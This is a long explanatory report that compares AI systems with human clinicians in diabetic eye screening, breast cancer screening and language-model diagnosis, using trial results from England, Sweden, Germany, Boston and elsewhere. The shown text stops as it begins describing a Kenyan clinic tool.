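Treatment for diabetic eye disease works best before the patient notices anything wrong, so the UK offers people with diabetes aged 12 or over an eye screening every one or two years. The UK National Screening Committee advises British ministers on screening, and its evidence review *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) describes how England grades the photographs. A first grader looks at every set and passes any with signs of disease to a second grader. If they disagree, a third grader decides. Photographs that are unreadable or show proliferative disease go straight to a grader who handles referrals. Patients with only background retinopathy wait for their next screening, while those with anything worse, including maculopathy, need a referral. When the first grader finds no disease, another grader checks only 10% of the sets.

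This system is a strong human baseline. By 2009–10, diabetic retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults in England, for the first time in at least five decades, according to an overview in Retinal Physician. But people have to grade more than 12 million photographs a year, and most patients have no disease. The proposals for England would therefore have AI take over the first grader's job of setting healthy eyes aside.

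### Twenty years or ten?

The first program to detect diabetic retinopathy automatically seems to date from 1996. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, by Johnson for AI Impacts, compares it and its successors with the average of 14 ophthalmologists from three papers. The last column of this table estimates the sensitivity and specificity each would have if its cut-off were set to make the two equal, assuming that the scores of sick and healthy eyes each follow a bell curve.

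| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Both, if equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ophthalmologist | 82% | 95% | 90% |
| First program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% | 86% |
| Program of 2007 | 86.2% | 76.8% | 82% |
| Program of 2013 | 96.8% | 59.4% | 85% |
| Another team's program, 2016 | 93.8% | 72.2% | 86% |
| Google, late 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% | 96% |

The 1996 program found more disease than the average ophthalmologist, but it raised more than three times as many false alarms. Programs tested over the next two decades showed no clear improvement, though the tests used different photographs and some looked for milder disease than others. Google then trained a deep neural network, which learns from labelled photographs which patterns matter. For a random pair of eyes from one test set, one that needed referral and one that didn't, the network would give the first a higher score 99.1% of the time. Johnson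 judges that it did about as well as the eight ophthalmologists who graded the same photographs.

Johnson concludes that machines took "around ten years" to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, and AI Impacts uses that figure for the task in its list of crossings. But the dates on the page, 1996 and late 2016, are twenty years apart. Counting from the 2007 program would give about ten years, but that program did worse than the one from 1996. The twenty years also cover only the time that programs spent just below the specialists. Johnson gives no score for a beginner, so the page doesn't show how long machines took to cross the whole human range. Progress seems to have stalled for many years, then jumped when a new method arrived.

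### The first system allowed to decide alone

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy in ordinary doctors' offices without a specialist reading the photographs. The evidence came from a trial of 900 primary care patients. The system detected disease beyond the mildest stage with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, above the goals of 85% and 82.5% set in advance.

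Those goals were fixed numbers, so the system did not have to beat doctors looking at the same patients. Its results correspond to about 89% in the last column of the table, slightly below the average ophthalmologist and well below Google's system. This ranking is rough because the patients and reference standards differed, but the trial doesn't show that IDx-DR had passed specialists. It may not have needed to, because fewer than two-thirds of American adults with diabetes have the recommended eye screening, and for many patients the alternative was no examination.

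A trial of 900 people also includes few people with advanced disease. About 1% of the London screening visits described below involved proliferative retinopathy. At that rate, the trial would have had nine patients with it, and a system that found all nine could still miss up to 28% of such cases.

The FDA has since cleared two more systems, EyeArt in 2020 and Aeye-DS. Clearance doesn't show how many clinics use them, and the United States has no national screening programme to count them. Use still seems patchy. Bonavitacola (2026), in *AAO 2026*, reports that a Boston specialist at the American Academy of Ophthalmology's October 2026 meeting relied mainly on case studies to show how AI could help underserved patients.

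### Eight systems on the same London patients

Companies usually test their systems on different patients, which makes the results hard to compare. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, compares eight commercial systems on the same photographs. The photographs came from 202,886 consecutive screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022, of which 201,438 had complete grades. The companies never saw the human grades, and none had trained its system on these photographs.

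| System | Sensitivity, disease needing referral | Specificity, no referral needed | False alarms, no disease at all | Proliferative disease flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 30.5% | 61.4% | 99.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 60.2% | 26.4% | 99.4% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 39.9% | 50.6% | 97.5% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 74.5% | 13.2% | 95.8% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 56.0% | 38.9% | 98.7% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.9% | 8.6% | 97.1% |
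| MONA | 84.2% | 86.5% | 4.3% | 96.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 75.4% | 18.2% | 97.7% |

England requires its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for disease that needs referral. Only Remidio meets both standards, and by a small margin. The specificity standard is a strict test for these systems, though, because they flag any sign of disease, including background retinopathy that needs no referral. Human first graders also pass those photographs on. The false alarm rate among patients with no disease is a better guide to wasted work, and it varies fourteenfold across the systems.

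Part of that variation comes from where each company set its cut-off. MONA raised fewer false alarms than EyeArt but missed more disease. But EyeArt beat EyeCheckup on both counts, so some systems are better than others at telling sick eyes from healthy ones. Of 24,479 visits with disease needing referral, NEC missed about 320 and Retmarker about 4,000. Most of the missed disease was background retinopathy with maculopathy, which seldom needed an urgent referral.

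Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems did at least as well as first graders at finding pre-proliferative and proliferative disease. First graders marked the patient as needing referral in 95.8% of proliferative cases, and every system flagged at least that share. But a system only had to detect some disease or fail to read the photographs for the case to count as flagged. First graders noticed some disease in 98.4% of proliferative cases and 99.4% of pre-proliferative ones, which was enough to send the photographs for further review. Only EyeArt and NEC beat both figures.

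Participation was also voluntary, so some of the 25 invited companies may have stayed out because they expected poor results. Google and the maker of IDx-DR were invited but didn't take part, so the study can't show whether their systems would have beaten London's graders.

### Differences between patients

For pre-proliferative and proliferative disease, each system's sensitivity usually varied by less than 2 percentage points between ethnic groups, sexes and levels of deprivation. It varied more with age, by up to 7 points. Human graders also do worse on older patients, whose cataracts and small pupils make for poor photographs. In a larger sample covering eight years and two London services, the people who did the first grading referred 99.4% of the youngest patients with active proliferative disease but 91.7% of those aged 75 or over.

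Some systems' detection of all disease needing referral varied widely between groups of patients. MONA found 90.2% of cases in patients under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. DRISTi found 91.0% in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients. False alarm rates also differed, though not always in the same direction. Among patients who needed no referral, EyeArt flagged 48.1% of Black patients and 35.8% of White patients, while DRISTi flagged 37.8% of Black patients and 54.4% of White patients. A hospital therefore can't assume that a system's average performance will hold for its own patients.

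### Why the comparison favours the first grader

The reference standard in London was the final human grade. When the first grader recorded no disease, someone else checked only one in ten of those cases. For the rest, the first grader's verdict counted as the correct answer.

Suppose that 1,000 patients have disease and the first grader misses 40. A second grader checks 4 of those 40 and finds the disease, but the other 36 are recorded as healthy. The records now list 964 patients with disease, so the first grader appears to have found 99.6% of them (960 of 964), when the true figure is 96%. Now suppose that a machine finds 980 of the 1,000, including 31 of the 36 recorded as healthy. Those 31 count as false alarms, so the machine is credited with 949 of the 964, or 98.4%. It scores lower than the first grader even though it found 20 more patients with disease.

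Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge this bias but argue that London's first graders are unlikely to have missed proliferative disease, because first graders at a second London service did about equally well. That service follows the same national rules for checking its graders, so the same bias would raise their scores too. First graders could also see each patient's eye-chart results, but the software couldn't. When the researchers added a rule that flagged anyone with poor eyesight, the lowest sensitivity among the eight systems rose from 83.7% to 87%.

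The bias makes matching the first graders more impressive, but it can't explain all the false alarms. If the graders had missed enough cases to account for NEC's false alarms, most of the patients they cleared would have had the disease.

Results elsewhere have been mixed. A study that tested seven unnamed systems on 23,724 American veterans found sensitivities ranging from 51% to 86%. The UK National Screening Committee's review covers 25 comparisons between a system and human graders, from seven studies that include the veterans study and the London one. The system's sensitivity was at least similar to the graders' in 16 comparisons, but its specificity also matched theirs in only three of those.

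### In the clinic

Photographs taken in a busy clinic are often worse than those in a test set. In Thailand, a Google system matched retina specialists in live community screening, but it rejected between 8% and 39% of the photographs as too poor to read. Dim rooms and bad internet connections also caused problems. Someone still has to examine the patients whose photographs are rejected, so a high rejection rate cancels much of the benefit, even if the system reads the rest accurately.

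A system that rejects too few photographs may be more dangerous. Human graders in London judged the photographs from about 5,600 visits unreadable. The published percentages imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of those visits, while MONA flagged about 36% and cleared the rest. MONA may have been able to read some photographs that people couldn't, but the grades don't show whether it did.

AI can also help patients without being more accurate than people. In an American trial among young people with diabetes, everyone offered an AI eye examination on the spot completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist completed theirs. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports a trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. Among patients whose disease needed referral, 35.9% of the AI group went to a specialist within eight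 weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard screening group. Most patients in both groups still didn't go, and detecting the disease doesn't reduce the damage unless it is treated.

### Why Scotland said yes and England hasn't

Scotland has used an automatic grader called iGradingM since 2011. It uses a support vector machine, an older and simpler machine-learning method than today's neural networks. It clears readable photographs in which it finds no disease and sends the rest to people. Fleming, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*, describe it as safe and cost-effective. But in the comparison that the English review cites, iGradingM was less sensitive than human graders at finding any disease.

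The machine's limited role makes this easier to accept. In Scotland it checks photographs before the human graders do, and everything it flags can still go through up to three levels of human grading. The 2024 proposal for England would remove the first human grader and send flagged photographs straight to the second. Going by the London figures, the second grader now sees photographs from roughly 40% of visits, including a 10% sample of the healthy ones. That would rise to about 54% with EyeArt in the first grader's place, and to about 76% with NEC. Nobody knows how second graders would react to seeing so many more healthy eyes.

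Scotland's experience also doesn't apply directly to England. England takes two photographs of each eye and has two software suppliers, while Scotland takes one photograph and has a single national software system.

In 2021, the committee's reviewers found evidence that one version of EyeArt was safe and cost-effective, but judged the overall evidence insufficient to support widespread use. Results depended heavily on where researchers had tested a system, and no study had compared patient outcomes under human and automated grading. The economic evidence was also limited.

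The committee's 2026 review finds, mainly from the London study, that some systems are now accurate enough. But it found no randomised trial comparing the two ways of grading in a service like England's, no study of whether patients kept more of their sight, and no recent British study of cost. An earlier estimate put the possible saving at £8–10 million a year. The reviewers recommend trying the best systems in working clinics, either to replace the first grader or, as in Scotland, to filter cases before the first grader sees them. They suggest that people at first recheck more than 10% of the cases the software clears.

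The committee opened a consultation on these findings in May, and its *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 3 August as the deadline. The latest posts on its blog in late November included no decision, so its recommendation against automated grading appears to stand.

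## Has AI passed radiologists at breast screening?

Radiologists supported by AI can find more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, while doing a little over half as much reading. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. The trial doesn't show that AI alone is better than radiologists. Doctors also have reason to be wary of good test results, because an earlier kind of software did well in tests but failed in practice.

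### The software that came before

In 1998, the FDA approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2009 review, cites an early test in which radiologists missed 21% of cancers and the software could have prevented 77% of those misses. In another, radiologists found 19.5% more cancers when they used the software. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, raised its payments for the software in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

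The first large study of everyday use, published in 2007, covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 American facilities. Seven of the facilities adopted the software during the study. The researchers used cancer registries to find out which women had cancer within a year of screening.

| At the seven facilities | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
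| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The fall in specificity is unlikely to be chance, but the rise in sensitivity could easily be, since only 156 of the women screened with the software had cancer. The researchers estimated that for each additional cancer found, radiologists recalled about 157 more women for tests and 15 had a biopsy. NEJM Clinician summarises a larger follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms, in which specificity fell by only half a percentage point but sensitivity still didn't improve.

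A 2015 study addressed two possible objections to earlier findings, that radiologists were still learning to use the software and that many facilities still used film. It compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, specificity was almost the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without. They may have used it on harder cases, so this doesn't prove that it made them worse, but there was no sign of a benefit that could justify its cost of over $400 million a year. The lead researcher, Constance Lehman, calls computer-aided detection (CAD) "a story of getting ahead of ourselves"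 in AuntMinnie's *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*.

The early tests mostly measured whether the software marked the cancers on selected mammograms. In ordinary screening, only about 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. By the most optimistic estimate, the software would help radiologists find one more of those five cancers, but they would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to do so. Radiologists were also less likely to act on a visible tumour if the software had left it unmarked.

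The software also tended to mark specks of calcium, a common sign of in situ cancer. In this type of cancer, abnormal cells have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. After the seven facilities adopted the software, their radiologists found 34% more in situ cancers and 12% fewer invasive ones, though chance could explain both changes.

### Tests on old scans

Around 2020, researchers were testing new deep-learning software on archived mammograms. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran one such system on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women whose cancers were diagnosed between screenings. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite other tests of the same product. In those tests, the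 software gave its top score, meant for about a tenth of all scans, to 87–90% of the cancers that radiologists had found and to 45% of those diagnosed later.

*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2024 review, covers six studies that reported error rates. Two of them counted only the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, so they could not have shown AI beating radiologists.

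Studies of old scans also can't show how radiologists will respond to an AI. In the British study described earlier, Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with Google's AI. Detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%. The AI also flagged a quarter of the cancers that had surfaced between screenings. These results are promising, but the older software had also done well in early tests.

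### How the Swedish trial worked

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial ran from April 2021 to December 2022 within Sweden's national screening programme. Only 172 of 106,106 women declined to take part. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the scan to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

In the other group, an AI system called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score. Most scans had no AI marks to distract them. For those scoring 8 or more, the radiologists read the images first and then turned on the marks. The system also flagged roughly the top 1% of scans, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an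 obvious false alarm.

The same 16 radiologists read scans from both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read. The researchers planned to stop the trial if radiologists using AI found as few as 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. When the researchers checked, after 80,000 women had been screened, radiologists using AI had found 6.1 per 1,000.

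*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports how many cancers were found and how much reading was done. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results after two years of follow-up.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
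|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| The same, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading and almost the same number of false alarms. At 50 scans an hour, that saves about 970 hours, or six months of one radiologist's time.

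Nearly all of this saving comes from dropping the second reader for most scans. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, the same procedure would save no readings and add a second reading for the scans with the highest scores.

### Cancers that surface between screenings

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, often because a woman notices a lump. This is a better test than agreement with radiologists because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the original scan. It is also better than counting the cancers found at screening, because that count can rise when radiologists find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers have often already caused symptoms, and they tend to be more aggressive.

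The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning they would accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the reduced workload. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the procedure narrowly met the non-inferiority criterion.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% as an established reduction, which is too strong. The difference is 11 women, and chance alone would often produce a gap that large between two identical groups. For an 80% chance of proving a 12% reduction, the trial would have needed nearly 600,000 women in each group. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These numbers are encouraging but small, and the researchers present them only as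 descriptions.

No reader could prevent every interval cancer, because some tumours grow after the screening or don't show up on a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37. If the share is similar in Sweden, a perfect human reader would have prevented about 29 of the control group's 93 interval cancers. An AI could do better only by detecting signs that people can't see.

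### Were the extra cancers worth finding?

Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers. But doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, at screening or in the following two years. Finding a cancer at screening rather than a year later doesn't change these totals, so apart from some chance variation, the 65 extra cancers must be ones that would otherwise have been found at the next screening or later, or never found.

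This matters for the rise in sensitivity, the trial's most impressive result. If the AI group had only 355 cancers in total and still had 82 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 77%. About half of the gain over the control group's 73.8% therefore comes from the extra cancers, and the value of that half depends on whether those cancers were dangerous.

The evidence on whether AI finds dangerous cancers early is mixed but mostly favourable. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening in the AI group, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Radiologists using AI found no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the kind least likely to cause harm, than the control group did (3 in each group). They found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the control group. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. Later screening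 rounds should help to settle the question, because if AI finds dangerous cancers early, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers, and especially fewer advanced ones, at the next round.

The benefit may also have grown as radiologists got used to the system. They had found 20% more cancers with AI among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned from seeing which of the AI's warnings were right, though chance could also explain the change.

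### What the radiologists contributed

MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it can't show how the AI would have done by itself. Lång and colleagues' 2023 report gives some idea, because it includes a table that breaks down the first 39,996 women in the AI group by the score the software gave their scans. The table leaves out 306 women whose scans the software failed to score.

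| AI score | Women | Recalled by radiologists | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 |

The AI ranked the scans very well. Of the cancers found, 85% were among the 7% of women with the top score. But recalling everyone with that score would have brought back about 2,670 women in whom the radiologists found no cancer, while the radiologists raised only 617 false alarms in the whole group. Even among the women whose scans the AI flagged as most suspicious, the radiologists recalled fewer than two in five, so the low rate of false alarms was largely due to them.

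The case for letting AI act alone looks stronger for scans with low scores. Radiologists read about 5,000 scans with scores from 1 to 7 for every cancer they found. If the AI had cleared those scans by itself, the clinic would have missed 6 of the 244 cancers and cut its reading by about 80% compared with the control group. It would also have avoided up to 253 false alarms, although some of those women had reported symptoms and would have needed tests anyway. This is a calculation made after the fact. The radiologists knew that these scans had low scores and may have read them less carefully, so a closer reading might have found more than six cancers.

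Gommers, the final report's first author, told ecancer that the trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist read each scan.

### Other limits of the trial

The women attended four screening sites, but radiologists at a single centre in Malmö read all the scans. Most of these radiologists were experienced, and they used one AI product and one make of mammography machine. They recalled only about 2% of women, while radiologists in the American study of 2015 recalled about 9%. AI might not leave false alarms unchanged among radiologists who raise many more of them. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, raises several of these limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), but considers the trial stronger evidence than earlier validation studies.

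The researchers did not measure deaths. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that they did not measure overdiagnosis either, so the effect of AI-supported reading on both is still unknown.

The product has also changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares the trial's version with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening in which radiologists found no cancer. It gave its top score to 44.5% of these, compared with 45.0% for the old version.

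### Germany and the second reader

The largest study of AI in everyday screening is Germany's PRAIM, which covered 463,094 women at 12 sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports that radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, a gain of about 18%. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully correct for. Still, the gain is similar to those in other studies. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, cites another study without random assignment in which detection rose by 17%, false alarms fell by 32% and the amount of reading fell by 34%.

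Some researchers have replaced the second reader with AI. Hernström and colleagues describe two such studies, of 55,581 women in Sweden and 15,953 in Hungary, in which one radiologist and an AI found 4–5% more cancers than two radiologists. In the Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI could send a scan to a meeting of two radiologists, who decided whether to recall the woman. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists who first read the scans couldn't see the AI's results. That makes the AI's contribution easier to isolate than in MASAI. But the gain was much smaller than MASAI's, so much of MASAI's benefit may have come from showing radiologists the scores and marks as they read.

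AI can also pick out women who need another test despite a clear mammogram, which radiologists don't normally do. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish trial that invited women with clear mammograms and AI scores in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among women who had the scan. Much of this difference is due to MRI itself, which would presumably have benefited both groups. But few programmes could afford to scan everyone, so a good way of choosing whom to scan is valuable.

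### Which programmes use it?

Some European screening programmes had begun using AI by early 2025, before MASAI's researchers had counted the interval cancers. Germany's national programme requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, so the AI in PRAIM assisted the radiologists but did not replace either of them.

Britain is running a trial, known as EDITH, before it decides whether AI can take over from the second human reader of mammograms. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes the study, which covers 700,000 women at 30 sites. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

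## Has AI passed doctors at diagnosis and treatment decisions?

General-purpose language models, like those behind ChatGPT, now do better than most doctors in tests of diagnosis from written descriptions of patients. There is much less evidence that they do better with real patients. In a large randomised trial in Kenya, clinic staff with a model's help did not clearly get better results than staff without it.

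The systems that read eye scans and mammograms were each built for a single task. These language models weren't built for medicine, but picked up medical knowledge while learning to predict text of all kinds. They will answer questions about any illness, so a test on one disease reveals little about how they would do on another.

### Written cases

Since the 1950s, researchers have tested diagnostic programs on difficult cases written up for doctors. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave 143 such cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The correct diagnosis was on the model's list of possibilities in 78.3% of cases and first on the list in 52%. The model did better than a doctor from an earlier study across the 101 cases where the researchers could compare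 them. It might have memorised some cases during training, but it scored only slightly lower on cases published after its training data ended (73.5%, compared with 79.8% on earlier cases), and chance could explain the difference.

The researchers also used three smaller sets of cases that doctors had worked through in earlier studies.

| Test | o1-preview | GPT-4 (an older model) | Doctors without AI |
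|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the reasoning in 20 teaching cases: perfect scores | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 (senior), 16 of 72 (trainee) |
| Deciding what to do next in 5 cases: median score | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| Diagnosing 6 unpublished cases: median score | 97% | 92% | 74% |

The model's lead in deciding what to do next is very large, but it was measured on only five cases. Its lead over doctors on the six unpublished cases could be due to chance. Doctors who were allowed to use GPT-4 on those six scored 76%, well below GPT-4's score on its own.

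The teaching cases also came with lists of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor must consider at the start. O1-preview typically named 92% of them, which was not significantly better than GPT-4 or the doctors. This share is arguably the most important measure for safety. Brodeur and colleagues first released the study as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), but dropped "superhuman" from the title of the journal version.

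### What a written case leaves out

To write up a case, someone has to question the patient, decide which answers matter and leave out the rest. That is a large part of a doctor's work, and a model given the finished case doesn't have to do it. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that results on such tidy cases may overstate how well models would do with the messy information in a real clinic.

A model that works only with text also can't examine anyone. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician in Nairobi named Njeri who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She credits an AI tool that checks her work with helping her catch a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. But the tool could only work from what she typed, so it depended on her to listen to the baby's chest.

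Written tests are also too small to detect rare harmful advice. By the rule of three, a model that gave no dangerous advice in 143 cases could still give it in up to 2% of cases. In a clinic network with 1,000 visits a day, that would be up to 20 patients a day.

The case usually ends once the model has answered, whereas a doctor has to follow up on test results, notice when a treatment isn't working and take responsibility if something goes wrong. Ordering too many tests also has no consequences in a written case. Brodeur told Fortune (2026) that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which could do more harm than good.

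### Actors and members of the public

Medical schools examine students by having them interview trained actors who play patients. Google has tested AMIE, its medical conversation system, in the same way and compared it with primary care doctors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMIE's diagnostic reasoning was comparable to the doctors' and in some respects better. The simulations covered first visits, management of a disease over several visits, and consultations that involved more than text.

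These tests require the model to gather the facts itself, but it questions a trained actor who knows the case and can answer clearly. Ordinary people find this harder. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine being in one of ten medical situations, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they might have and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

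The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The participants without a chatbot did better. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that nearly half of them named one.

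Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 30 conversations that the researchers read, 16 participants left important details out of their first message, and only 7 of those added more later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

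The larger loss came afterwards, when participants saw a correct suggestion but left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

The models were much weaker at deciding how urgently someone needed care. Even with the full description, they chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time on average. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time and tended to underestimate the urgency. Accuracy did not differ significantly between participants who used a model and those who didn't.

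Bean and colleagues also had another model play the patient, a method companies might use to look for such problems more cheaply. The simulated patients got better results than real people did, and their scores were only weakly related to the real ones, so the simulations were a poor guide to which situations would cause trouble.

### Real emergency records

Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1, the full version of o1-preview, on the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and two senior doctors each listed likely diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit, using only the text recorded by then. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often the lists from the model and from each doctor contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

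| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, the model was right about nine more of them than the better doctor was. By the time they were admitted, its lead had shrunk to two patients. The two doctors differed by four to seven patients, so other doctors might well have matched the model at admission. Two doctors are too few to show where the model falls within the range of human performance.

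The model's lead was largest when there was the least information. This is surprising because, according to M3 Global Research's summary, another 2026 study, by Rao and colleagues, found that language models settle on a diagnosis too early when several are still possible. Both findings could be true if models are good at listing possible diagnoses but poor at keeping several open as the case develops.

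Emergency doctors also spend much of their effort on decisions other than diagnosis, such as whom to treat first, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, calls the study's press release "too optimistic" for claiming that the model beat doctors at emergency room decisions, when its task was to give a second opinion on the diagnosis.

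### A hundred patients in Boston

Google and a Boston hospital tested AMIE with real patients between April and November 2025 (Brodeur, Koshy et al.). This version used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model with no extra medical training. One hundred adults with urgent care appointments described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before their visit. A doctor watched every chat live, ready to interrupt if the patient was at risk, but never had to. Because there were only 100 chats, the true rate of dangerous chats could still be as high as 3%.

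AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it in the top three in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know which plans were AMIE's found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinic's own staff in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans. They rated the staff's plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

The comparison has biases in both directions. The clinic's staff could examine the patient and read AMIE's chat before the appointment, which should have helped them. But the study scored both the staff and AMIE against the final diagnosis in the patient's medical records, and AMIE's suggestions could have influenced that diagnosis. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone whose main language wasn't English.

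The 90% figure is most comparable to the middle row of the table for Bean's study, where the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. AMIE kept asking questions until it had the information it was missing about the case, which may explain some of the difference. The patients then discussed its suggestions with a professional rather than having to choose among them alone.

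### The Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship but no medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit. It then shows a green light for no problem, yellow for moderate concerns, or red for a possible danger. The officer must open a red alert before continuing.

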